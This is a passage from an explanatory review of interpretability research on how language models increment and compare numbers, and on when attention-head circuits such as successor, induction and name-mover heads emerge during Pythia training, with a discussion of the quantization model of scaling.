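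Sparse autoencoders can produce patterns that aren't in the model itself, so Gould and colleagues looked for the same structure with other methods. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal vectors, to recover the last digit of numerals. The probe then gave the right answer for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words, months and Roman numerals. The activations of individual neurons in the first MLP layer also peaked at intervals of ten numbers. Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2 model showed the same pattern.

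If the head really uses these features, then swapping them should change its output. Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted f₅ and added f₇, scaling both by the same factor k:

MLP₀(W_E("fifth")) − k·f₅ + k·f₇

The head should now treat the vector as "seventh" and favour "eighth", and it did. Swaps that replaced a digit with a larger one worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

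Swaps to a smaller digit usually failed. Changing "35" to look like "33" should lead to "34", but the head's output favoured numbers in the forties. This happens because successor heads have a greater-than bias, meaning they give much higher logits to later members of a series than to earlier ones. The mod-10 features lack this bias, so it must come from other numerical information. These features also failed to steer days and letters at all, although the head increments both. The mod-10 features therefore describe only part of how the head works.

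### What the head does in ordinary text

The calculation from weights doesn't measure how often a model needs the head, so Gould and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, its training text. At each position, they replaced the successor head's direct contribution to the output with its average value, then examined the cases where this made the prediction worse.

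Naming the next item accounted for 38% of the loss that the head saved. The head also had three other uses:

- It completed acronyms, as in "access points (" followed by "AP".
- It raised items further along a series, such as "third" after "first".
- It copied words from earlier in the text.

When the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on random other text, rather than with its average output, incrementing accounted for 33% of the head's reduction in loss, acronyms and copying for 11% each, and predicting larger items for 10%. The rest fitted none of these categories. A name like "successor head" therefore describes only a head's main function, and ablating the head removes its other functions too.

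Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts that required the next label in a numbered list, including footnote markers, lettered lists and citations. In all 64, the successor head raised the logit of the correct label more than any other head did. They describe this as evidence that the head is necessary for the task, but the test only compares heads with one another. It does not measure what MLP layers contribute or whether the model would fail without the head.

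### Shared heads for numerals, number words and months

In GPT-2 small, MLP layers matter a great deal even for naming the next item in a series. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* describes the circuits that this model uses to continue series of months, numerals and number words. The prompts placed each series among other words, as in "Kyle was born in February. Anthony was born in March. Madison was born in".

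The researchers removed components one at a time and kept those without which performance fell below 80% of the full model's. Removal meant substituting the component's average output on prompts with the series members in random order. Four heads were important in all three circuits:

| Head | Apparent role | Fall in performance: numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Responds to repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
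| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a series | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Brings recent members to the final position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Successor head | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 appears to respond to order, not just type. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. At the final position, head 9.1 attends strongly to only the latest member of the series. Head 9.1 had a successor score of about 87% on numerals from 1 to 97.

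Yet removing MLP layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90%, far more than removing head 9.1. The logit lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer, showed that the model usually did not predict the next member before MLP layer 9 but did after it. The researchers conclude that this layer does most of the incrementing and that head 9.1 may only reinforce the answer or serve as a backup. This is consistent with the results from Pythia-1.4B, where the successor head was the strongest head but nobody compared it with the MLP layers.

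They found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. One of them, head 20.17, had a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.46%. Removing the heads in any one of the three circuits made the model fail at least 92% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it could otherwise do, while removing random sets of heads made it fail 20 to 33% of them. The same heads therefore seem to support some arithmetic, but removing a whole set at once cannot show which heads matter.

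### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) give the most detailed account of how a model works out which number is larger. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about the war that began in 1732, using 120 nouns and start years from the 12th to the 18th centuries. They left out years that are a single token in GPT-2, such as 1700, because the model would never normally complete them from "17".

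They scored the model by the probability it gave to all valid endings minus the probability it gave to all invalid ones. For a start year of 1732, this is

probability difference = P(33 to 99) − P(00 to 32)

Scores range from −100%, for a model that always chooses an invalid year, to 100%, for a perfect model. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. The probabilities it gave to later years fell off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because it had learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

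A model could also score well by always answering "99". Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it (33 and 31 in the example). The difference averaged 6.0%, so the model's predictions depend on the start year.

To find the components responsible, they used path patching, which Wang and colleagues had applied to the sentence about John and Mary. The replacement sentence had a start year ending in 01. Nearly every ending is valid after 01, so a component that receives this input will also raise the probability of years too early for 1732, which lowers the score.

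The resulting circuit has seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the "32" in "1732" and carry the start year to that position, where the model uses it. Hanna and colleagues converted the heads' outputs into logits and found that the heads raised "32" more than any other token. On their own, the heads would therefore favour an answer that the task counts as wrong.

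MLP layers cannot look at earlier positions, but once "32" has arrived they can process it. Layers 9 and 10 raise the years above the start year. Layer 11 does something similar, mostly for the first 50 years. Layer 8 works mainly through the layers after it, as Hanna and colleagues found when they patched each layer's direct effect on the output separately from its effect on later layers:

| MLP layer | Fall in performance, direct effect patched | Fall in performance, effect through later MLP layers patched |
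|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last in the model, so it can act only directly.

When the rest of the model received the sentence with 01, the circuit still produced a probability difference of 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the full model's performance. When the circuit received 01 and everything else received the real year, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. So the circuit is largely sufficient for the task, and the model cannot do it without the circuit.

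As far as these experiments can show, GPT-2 small makes the comparison outside its attention heads. During training, a model might therefore develop heads that carry the start year long before its MLP layers can use it, and its score on the greater-than task would not reveal those heads.

### How MLP layers could compare two years

The comparison takes several neurons, because one neuron's activation can only scale a fixed pattern of logits, and the right pattern changes with the start year. The boundary moves from 32 to 80, for example, when the start year changes from 1732 to 1780. Hanna and colleagues found that most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 had almost no effect on the task. The ten most important neurons each raised the logits of some years and lowered those of others, and their sum approximated greater-than.

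The vectors that the heads pass to the MLP layers are arranged in order of the start year, which could make the comparison easier. However, the evidence that the model relies on this order is weak, because removing all the information about the year that a linear method can extract from the heads' outputs reduced the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

Beyond wars, the circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on sentences about price ranges and about events that "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" (where YY stands for two digits). For a bare list of increasing years, it recovered 67.8% of performance, and adding an MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

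But the circuit also activates when it should not. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicts later years, and it makes the same mistake with dates BC, where the numbers should go down. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, the model uses other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorised answers and a general understanding of greater-than. MLP layers that had memorised which years follow each start year could produce the same results.

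### Where incrementing and comparing overlap

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small is in both circuits. It is the successor head that helps the model continue a series, and the only head that Hanna and colleagues picked out early on for its direct effect on the greater-than task.

Because of the greater-than bias, one head might be useful for both incrementing and comparing numbers. A successor head that attends to "32" should raise "33" most, but it should also favour later numbers over earlier ones. That would help a model predict the year a war ended, where every later year is valid. On ordinary text, too, about a tenth of the benefit from Pythia-1.4B's successor head came from cases where the correct word was further along the series than the next item.

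The bias could therefore give head 9.1 a part in the comparison itself, though probably a small one, because the heads in GPT-2 small have weaker direct effects than the MLP layers. However, Gould and colleagues measured the bias in detail in Pythia-1.4B, and not on the greater-than task.

### How newer models compare numbers

GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and its task had only one number to compare against. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba about sixty times larger than GPT-2 small. They asked it to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is".

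The division of labour is similar. A single head in layer 14 attends to the first number and copies information about it to the position of the second. There the model adds the two together, so that the residual stream contains

x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that convert each number into a distance along its direction. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, and a straight line separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger.

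Twelve neurons then do much of the comparing. Six in the MLP of layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane, for instance by comparing the numbers only within a certain range. Six more in layer 15 combine these partial results into a result for the whole range. When the researchers moved the point on the plane but held the twelve neurons' activations fixed, the model's answer changed much less often.

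The model records the position of the larger number rather than its value. When researchers copied the internal state from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered "3" instead of "60". The copied state evidently encoded "the first number is larger", and the model then looked up the first number in the current text. With three numbers, the model appears to record at each one whether it is the largest so far.

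Hindupur and colleagues used pairs of two-digit numbers that were at least 10 apart, so their first digits always differed. The researchers show through interventions that these components can control the answer, but do not claim that this is the only way the model can reach it.

Comparing numbers is harder when the answer also depends on their units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two measurements was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models seem to weigh two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, rather than convert both measurements to the same unit. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

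Errors clustered where the two quantities were close. To see which account predicted the models' preferences better, Sasaki and colleagues defined the true margin between quantities r₁u₁ and r₂u₂ as

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

where s(u) is the size of a unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it is about −0.04, so the second is slightly larger. Across metric lengths, this margin explained 69% of the variation in the preferences of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Knowing only which number and which unit were larger explained 82%.

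Among close pairs, the figures were 2% and 76%. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the margin hardly varies among close pairs. But intervening on the number and unit differences also shifted the models' answers more effectively than intervening on the alternatives tested.

Some models internally represent which of two numbers is larger but still answer incorrectly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered 50 to 70% correctly, while linear probes on their internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were.

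A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this result alone does not show where the failure occurs. Fine-tuning on the task provides some further evidence. It raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the models were also rewarded for a clearer internal comparison. Yuchi and colleagues found that the models were 100% accurate without fine-tuning when both numbers were in the same notation.

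### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known comparison error models make is claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) attributes it to tokenization. Llama 3, for example, keeps up to three digits together, so the part after the decimal point is "11" in one number and "9" in the other. As whole numbers, 11 is larger than 9, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in section numbers and software versions.

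Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can get the same pair right or wrong depending on the wording. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, nearly always wrong in its standard chat format, and always right in a plainer format.

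Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain format into the question-and-answer format, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction produced the error. So for this pair, the output of these heads can determine whether the model gets the comparison right.

Sandoval also claims that the even-numbered heads in this layer handle numerical comparison, and that any eight of them are enough to fix the error. The evidence for this is weak. Only two of five pairs of decimals produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on one but failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. The thousand repeated runs add little evidence, because the model was set to choose its most likely answer every time. Heads are also numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no obvious reason for even-numbered heads to share a function.

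For plain comparisons, direct tests contradict Ni's description of such errors as routine even in leading models. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of them were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting a list and placing a number in the right interval. Kreitner and colleagues told the commercial models not to use a calculator but could not rule out that they had.

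The remaining errors are mostly in smaller models and in pairs whose two numbers are written in different notations. In tests by Yuchi and colleagues, even OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, got 94% of these mixed-notation pairs right. Its mistakes were most common when the two numbers were close.

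## When these heads appear in models of different sizes

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Most of the heads they followed appeared after a few billion of the roughly 300 billion training tokens in every model, even though the largest model they traced has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest and larger models end training with better predictions.

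### Four tasks and seven model sizes

The study measured task performance in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It looked for circuits in the five models up to 2.8 billion parameters, because the two largest would have needed too much computing. The tasks were:

| Task | Example | Correct completion | Measure | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | the sentence about John and Mary | "Mary", not "John" | logit difference | 70 |
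| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | the sentence about the war that began in 1732 | 33 to 99, not 00 to 32 | probability difference | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | probability difference | 200 |

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn. All the models except the smallest tended to reach about the same final performance, so the comparison is mainly about when they learned the tasks, not how well.

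The results about when heads appear come from only two tasks, IOI and greater-than, because attention heads matter much less for the other two, which rely mostly on MLP layers.

### How the circuits were found

Studying five models on four tasks at 154 checkpoints meant finding 3,080 circuits. Patching every connection separately would have been far too slow, because each test requires another run of the model and GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections.

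Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). It estimates the effect of patching every connection at once. To do this it uses gradients, which measure how much a model's loss would change if one of its internal values changed slightly. Here the loss is the task score with its sign reversed, so a higher loss means worse performance. For the IOI task, the method works like this:

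1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and record what each component outputs.
2. For each connection, subtract the original output of the sending component from its corrupted output. This is the change that patching the connection would make.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving component.
4. Multiply the change by the gradient to estimate how much patching the connection would raise the loss.

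An earlier method, edge attribution patching (EAP), calculates the gradient only on the original sentence. This can miss an important connection. If the model is already very confident in "Mary", a slight change to one connection may make no difference, even though replacing its whole value would. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted sentence and the original. There is no sentence halfway between two others, so the method blends the vectors that represent their tokens. The score for a connection from component u to component v is

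score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ gₖ(v), for k from 1 to m

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted sentences. The term gₖ(v) is the gradient at the input of v when the model receives a blend that lies k/m of the way from the corrupted sentence to the original. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

A greedy search then builds a circuit from the connections with the largest scores in absolute value, so a circuit can include a head that harms performance. Tigges and colleagues searched sizes from a single connection up to 5% of all connections to find the smallest circuit that met their 80% performance requirement.

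On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Patching connections individually sometimes gave more faithful circuits than either method. However, the 80% requirement is tested directly on the model, so it would reveal a circuit that was badly wrong because of poor estimates, though not one that was merely incomplete.

### When each type of head appears

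At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in the circuit for four behaviours. They used the prefix-matching score for induction heads, the CSPA score for copy-suppression heads, and, for name-mover heads, the copying test that Wang and colleagues had applied in GPT-2 small. They wrote their own version of the successor score because Gould and colleagues had not released their code.

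They then added up each score over all the heads in the circuit and normalised the sum across checkpoints. The resulting curves show how strong each behaviour is at each checkpoint relative to the model's other checkpoints.

| Head type | Circuit | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Greater-than | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Greater-than | In a similar window |
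| Name-mover | IOI | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | IOI | On the same timescale, but at varying speeds and strengths |
| Duplicate-token | IOI | No curve published |

The models' abilities develop at about the same time as the heads. Performance on the greater-than task rises immediately after the induction heads appear, and performance on IOI rises with the name-mover heads or just after them. Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads are responsible for the models learning these tasks.

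The timing alone is weaker evidence than that, because when two things develop in the same few billion tokens, one need not cause the other. The study did not prevent a head from forming to see whether the ability still developed. For greater-than, the heads are only part of the mechanism. MLP layers do nearly all of the comparing in GPT-2 small, and if Pythia works the same way, its MLP layers must also have developed by the time the ability appears. Tigges and colleagues did not track them, because researchers know little about what the relevant neurons do outside this task.

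The absence of duplicate-token heads is a significant gap, because they respond to repeated words more directly than any other type. Tigges and colleagues calculated duplicate-token scores, but used them to classify heads in the IOI circuit, not to plot when those heads appeared. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) also searched for duplicate-token heads in the checkpoints of three models with about 1 billion active parameters, but its main emergence dates are for induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that attend to the first token. It is plausible that duplicate-token heads appear at the same time as the heads around them, but neither study shows this.

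### A limit on how much size helps

On every task, Tigges and colleagues found a size beyond which additional parameters no longer made a model learn faster. This surprised them, since earlier studies had found that larger models learn some tasks sooner. All models with more than 70 million parameters learned the gendered-pronoun task at roughly the same rate, as did all models with more than 160 million on the greater-than task.

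Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest. The largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned it more slowly, and their learning curves were more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. The study did not look for circuits in these two models, so it cannot show whether their name-mover heads also formed late. One possible cause of the slower learning is that Pythia's larger models train with lower learning rates, but the study did not test this.

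Tigges and colleagues saw a similar limit in data that EleutherAI had collected while training Pythia. The data covered four multiple-choice tests: SciQ and ARC Easy on school science, PIQA on everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande on working out what an ambiguous word refers to. These are harder than the four main tasks, so the limit does not seem to apply only to tasks that a small model can master.

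They suggest that heads could explain the limit. If heads cannot form before a certain point in training, even in a large model, neither can the abilities that depend on them. This may be true of IOI, but it cannot fully explain the limit, because beyond a certain size, larger models were also no faster at learning gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement, where heads play little part. Either MLP layers are subject to a similar limit, or something that affects the whole model limits how fast it learns.

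### How precise "the same time" is

Pythia's checkpoints in the relevant period are at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. As in the earlier work on induction heads, these gaps are wide enough that one model could need nearly twice as many tokens as another to develop the heads without the difference being visible.

To see how large an effect of size this could hide, suppose that the token count at which a head appears falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

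tokens at emergence ∝ N^(−a)

N increases 40-fold between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. A twofold difference in timing over that range corresponds to a = log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19, so a weak effect of size could go unnoticed between two checkpoints. But the data rule out an effect as strong as a = 1 (timing inversely proportional to size), which would make the heads appear 40 times earlier in the largest of these models than in the smallest.

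The reported range for name-mover heads is wider, from 2 to 8 billion tokens. This factor of four looks narrow in the published plots because it takes up roughly an eighth of their logarithmic axis, which runs from about 10 million to 300 billion tokens. The heads do appear close together compared with the whole of training, but whether that is close enough to count as "the same time" depends on what one wants to explain. Supporting a theory in which size makes no difference at all would require more precise dates.

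Studies that use fewer checkpoints are less precise still. Xu reports that induction and previous-token heads form in the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in that study, 2.1% corresponds to a checkpoint at 6.3 billion tokens, and the previous one examined was at 1.1 billion, which leaves a nearly sixfold range. Getting better dates requires training new models and saving them more often. Aoyama and colleagues did this with small two-layer models, saving 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens, whereas Pythia has 11 up to about that point.

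### What the curves leave out

The normalised curves cannot show whether a behaviour is stronger in one model than in another. Tigges and colleagues plotted the original scores in a shorter version of the study, which they presented at a workshop in August 2024. In that version, the axis for copy suppression is marked up to 0.4 in the plot that compares model sizes, but only up to 0.006 in a plot of the heads in Pythia-160M. If the scores in both plots are on the same scale, copy suppression in Pythia-160M is extremely weak by this measure, though a normalised curve could still make it look as strong as in any other model.

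Normalising can also change the apparent timing. Suppose the summed scores of two models both reach 1 at 4 billion tokens. The first model's sum then stays at 1, while the second's keeps growing to 4 as more heads develop the behaviour. Dividing each curve by its maximum would put the first model at 100% at 4 billion tokens and the second at 25%, so the second would appear to develop the behaviour later. This could matter in Pythia, because Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits, with more heads performing the same function.

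The full version is also not entirely clear about what its curves represent. Each curve is first described as a sum over all the heads in the circuit, but a later passage describes the plot as showing only the top head of each type. That passage is probably left over from the workshop version, whose plot followed a single head per model, the one in the circuit that showed the behaviour earliest. Both versions give the same windows.

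The sum includes only heads that are in the circuit at that checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits are generally not meaningful at early checkpoints, when the model performs poorly, so a head that already copies names may not count towards the sum until the model begins to do the task. The head and the ability would then seem to appear together even if the head came first.

Following a single head through training largely avoids this problem. But larger models have more heads, and the earliest of many will tend to appear sooner than the earliest of a few. Choosing the earliest head could therefore make larger models seem to develop these heads sooner than they do, and hide a delay. The curves also show that some heads later lose their function, which a date of first appearance does not capture.

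### Successor heads without a phase change

Gould and colleagues had already tracked successor heads through training and reached what looks like a different conclusion. They plotted the highest successor score of any head at successive checkpoints in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford University. They noted that induction heads are associated with a consistent phase change, an abrupt shift that occurs in every model, but they did not observe one for successor heads.

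Tigges and colleagues studied the same three Pythia models, so the difference cannot come from the choice of Pythia sizes. It could easily come from how the two groups measured and plotted the heads:

| | Gould and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads included | The best in the whole model | All those in the greater-than circuit |
| Score | Original | Normalised sum |
| Series tested | Eight, including letters and ordinal words | Numbers in digits and words, days and months |
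| Counts as correct if the next item beats | The other items in its series | Every other item in the dataset |
| Time axis | Linear | Logarithmic |

The time axis may matter most. The Pythia plot by Gould and colleagues has a mark every 20,000 updates, or about 42 billion tokens, so the window from 2 to 8 billion tokens fits into the first fifth of the first interval. Heads that appeared at 2 billion tokens in one model and 8 billion in another would both seem to appear at the very start. Most of the curve would show later training, when scores may drift up or down differently in different models.

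The scoring rules could also affect the shape of the curves. In the original test, a head given "Monday" has to rank "Tuesday" above only the other days. In the version by Tigges and colleagues, it must also rank "Tuesday" above every month and number in the dataset. A head that has learned the order of the days but does not yet separate days from numbers would pass the first test and fail the second, so the second score could stay low for longer and then rise more suddenly.

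The two findings are also compatible. Successor heads could begin to form at a similar point in every model and then develop gradually, at a different pace in each, which would produce a shared window but no consistent phase change. Tigges and colleagues say only that successor heads emerge in a similar timeframe to induction heads, without giving a precise range, so the evidence for shared timing is less specific than it is for name-mover heads. Plotting the original scores of the same heads on a logarithmic axis would show whether any real disagreement remains.

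### Heads that help distinguish word senses

In a later study, *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found changes at similar points in training for a very different ability. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and a model has to use the preceding word to tell the two meanings apart. The study examined when Pythia models learn to do this, using 504 pairs of sentences that people had rated for how related the two uses of a word were.

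For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the ambiguous word in the two sentences. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explained. Performance changed markedly at 1,000 and 2,000 updates, or 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

Those figures are less exact than they appear, because they are the first two Pythia checkpoints after the one at 1.1 billion tokens. For most model sizes, Rivière and Trott used only 20 checkpoints, and the next one was at 10.5 billion tokens. They examined all 154 checkpoints only for a model with 14 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the study by Tigges and colleagues.

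That model had nearly reached its final R² of 0.15 by 4.2 billion tokens. Larger models kept improving well after that and ended much higher, at 0.52 for 410 million parameters and 0.60 for 6.9 billion. Models of different sizes therefore start improving at similar points in training, but how long they keep improving and how good they become depend heavily on size.

In the smallest model, two heads in the same layer (3.1 and 3.2) increased their attention to the informative word, such as "marinated", as performance improved. Removing the candidate heads made the models worse at distinguishing senses, especially the smallest one. But in these sentences the informative word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the preceding word would also appear to specialize in word senses. Rivière and Trott tested this by inserting words between the two, as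 in "tense kind of atmosphere", and by changing the informative word's part of speech. The heads in the smallest model were not very robust to these changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model were. At least in the smallest model, then, the early improvement may largely reflect the formation of previous-token heads.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, directly measured when heads that attend to the preceding token appear during training. These heads are a useful test because induction heads depend on them in Pythia. The study used a later release of Pythia, with nine training runs from different seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, Trott recorded the largest average share of attention that any head put on the preceding token in ordinary stories.

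The curves were very similar. Strong attention to the preceding token emerged at around 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the number of updates explained 95% of the variation across all the runs. Trott measured only attention and did not test what the heads contributed to the models' predictions.

Trott also looked for smaller differences by dating the point at which attention began to rise sharply. That date depends on how sharp the rise must be, so Trott averaged the dates from a range of thresholds. Larger models started slightly earlier, and their attention to the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher. With so few checkpoints near the event, it is uncertain how much earlier they started, but the tendency to start earlier was statistically significant. This fits the results of Tigges and colleagues on IOI, where the 410-million-parameter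 model learned faster than the 160-million-parameter one, and the advantage of size disappeared only in larger models.

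## The explanation from how often a pattern occurs in the training text

The models in each Pythia set are trained on the same text, so a pattern that occurs once in a hundred tokens comes up equally often for a model with 70 million parameters and for one with 2.8 billion. If a model learns a skill once it has had enough occasions to use it, models of very different sizes should learn that skill at about the same point in training. Tigges and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the shared timing and link it to the theory of learning in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

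### Skills in order of use

When developers make a language model larger or train it for longer, its average loss falls smoothly, yet individual abilities can appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues propose that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. At any moment a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
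2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law.

If k is a skill's rank, with 1 for the most frequent, the third assumption means that

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where p(k) is the probability that skill k helps with a randomly chosen prediction and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, for example, the tenth skill is useful a hundredth as often as the first. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then the loss that remains after n skills is proportional to n^−α, which is a smooth curve.

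The theory has two versions of how long a skill takes to learn. In the first, a model trains repeatedly on a limited dataset and learns a skill only if the dataset contains at least τ examples of it. In the second, the model reads each text once, and the speed of training is the limit. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the number of updates a skill requires in this case is proportional to 1/p(k). The second version is closer to how the Pythia models were trained, since they go through the full Pile about once. In either version, a skill that is useful half as often takes twice as much text to learn.

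Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers built the separate skills and power-law frequencies into the problem, so the result shows that the theory can work but doesn't show that language has the same structure.

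### Why model size can drop out

Size enters the theory only as a limit on how many skills a model can hold. If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. With the threshold version, the model learns skill k after

tokens(k) = τ / p(k), provided that k ≤ N/C

The number of parameters, N, appears in the condition but not in the formula for the token count. Extra parameters therefore let a model learn rarer skills later in training but don't change when it learns the common ones.

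Suppose the threshold is 20 million uses, and the two most frequent skills are X, which helps with one token in 100, and Y, which helps with one in 1,000. Training reaches the 20-millionth use of X after 2 billion tokens and the 20-millionth use of Y after 20 billion.

| The model has room for | It learns X after | It learns Y after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 skill | 2 billion tokens | never |
| 2 skills | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
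| 1,000 skills | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that there is a limit to how much a model's size speeds up learning. It also fits the fact that Pythia-70M never learns the task with John and Mary. The theory does not explain why the two largest Pythia models learned that task more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

Even fairly large models can lack the capacity to learn a skill. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four OLMo-2 models as they learned to compare entities by some value. All four first relied on how frequent the entities were and then on their position in the prompt. But the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to use the values, which the paper attributes to a lack of capacity and to how rarely such comparisons help predict ordinary text. The argument that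 model size doesn't affect when a skill develops therefore applies only to skills that all the models can learn.

The explanation also depends on treating capacity and text as separate limits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because larger networks in practice learn more efficiently from the same amount of data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the theory does not determine how the two limits combine. If they combine gradually, a larger model could learn even the common skills somewhat sooner.

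### Whether real models learn in this order

To look for quanta in a real language model, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the Pythia suite predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model predicts such tokens in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, and one consisted of numbers that continued a sequence.

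The theory predicts how quickly the groups shrink from largest to smallest. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory, but it would also be compatible with many other theories. The researchers also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than at one. Either most predictions draw on many skills, or learning is less discrete than the theory assumes.

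The order in which models learn is easier to check. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital. They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. Copying came first, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, although the points in training at which models reached that accuracy varied.

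The frequency explanation predicts a stable order for models trained on the same text. But the models in this study came from families with different training data, and one was trained on much more code than another. Frequency could still explain the order if the same skills are common in almost any large collection of text. Or the order may depend on something else, such as difficulty or which skills build on others. Liu and colleagues point out that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, but in their tests combined tasks mostly emerged after their component tasks.

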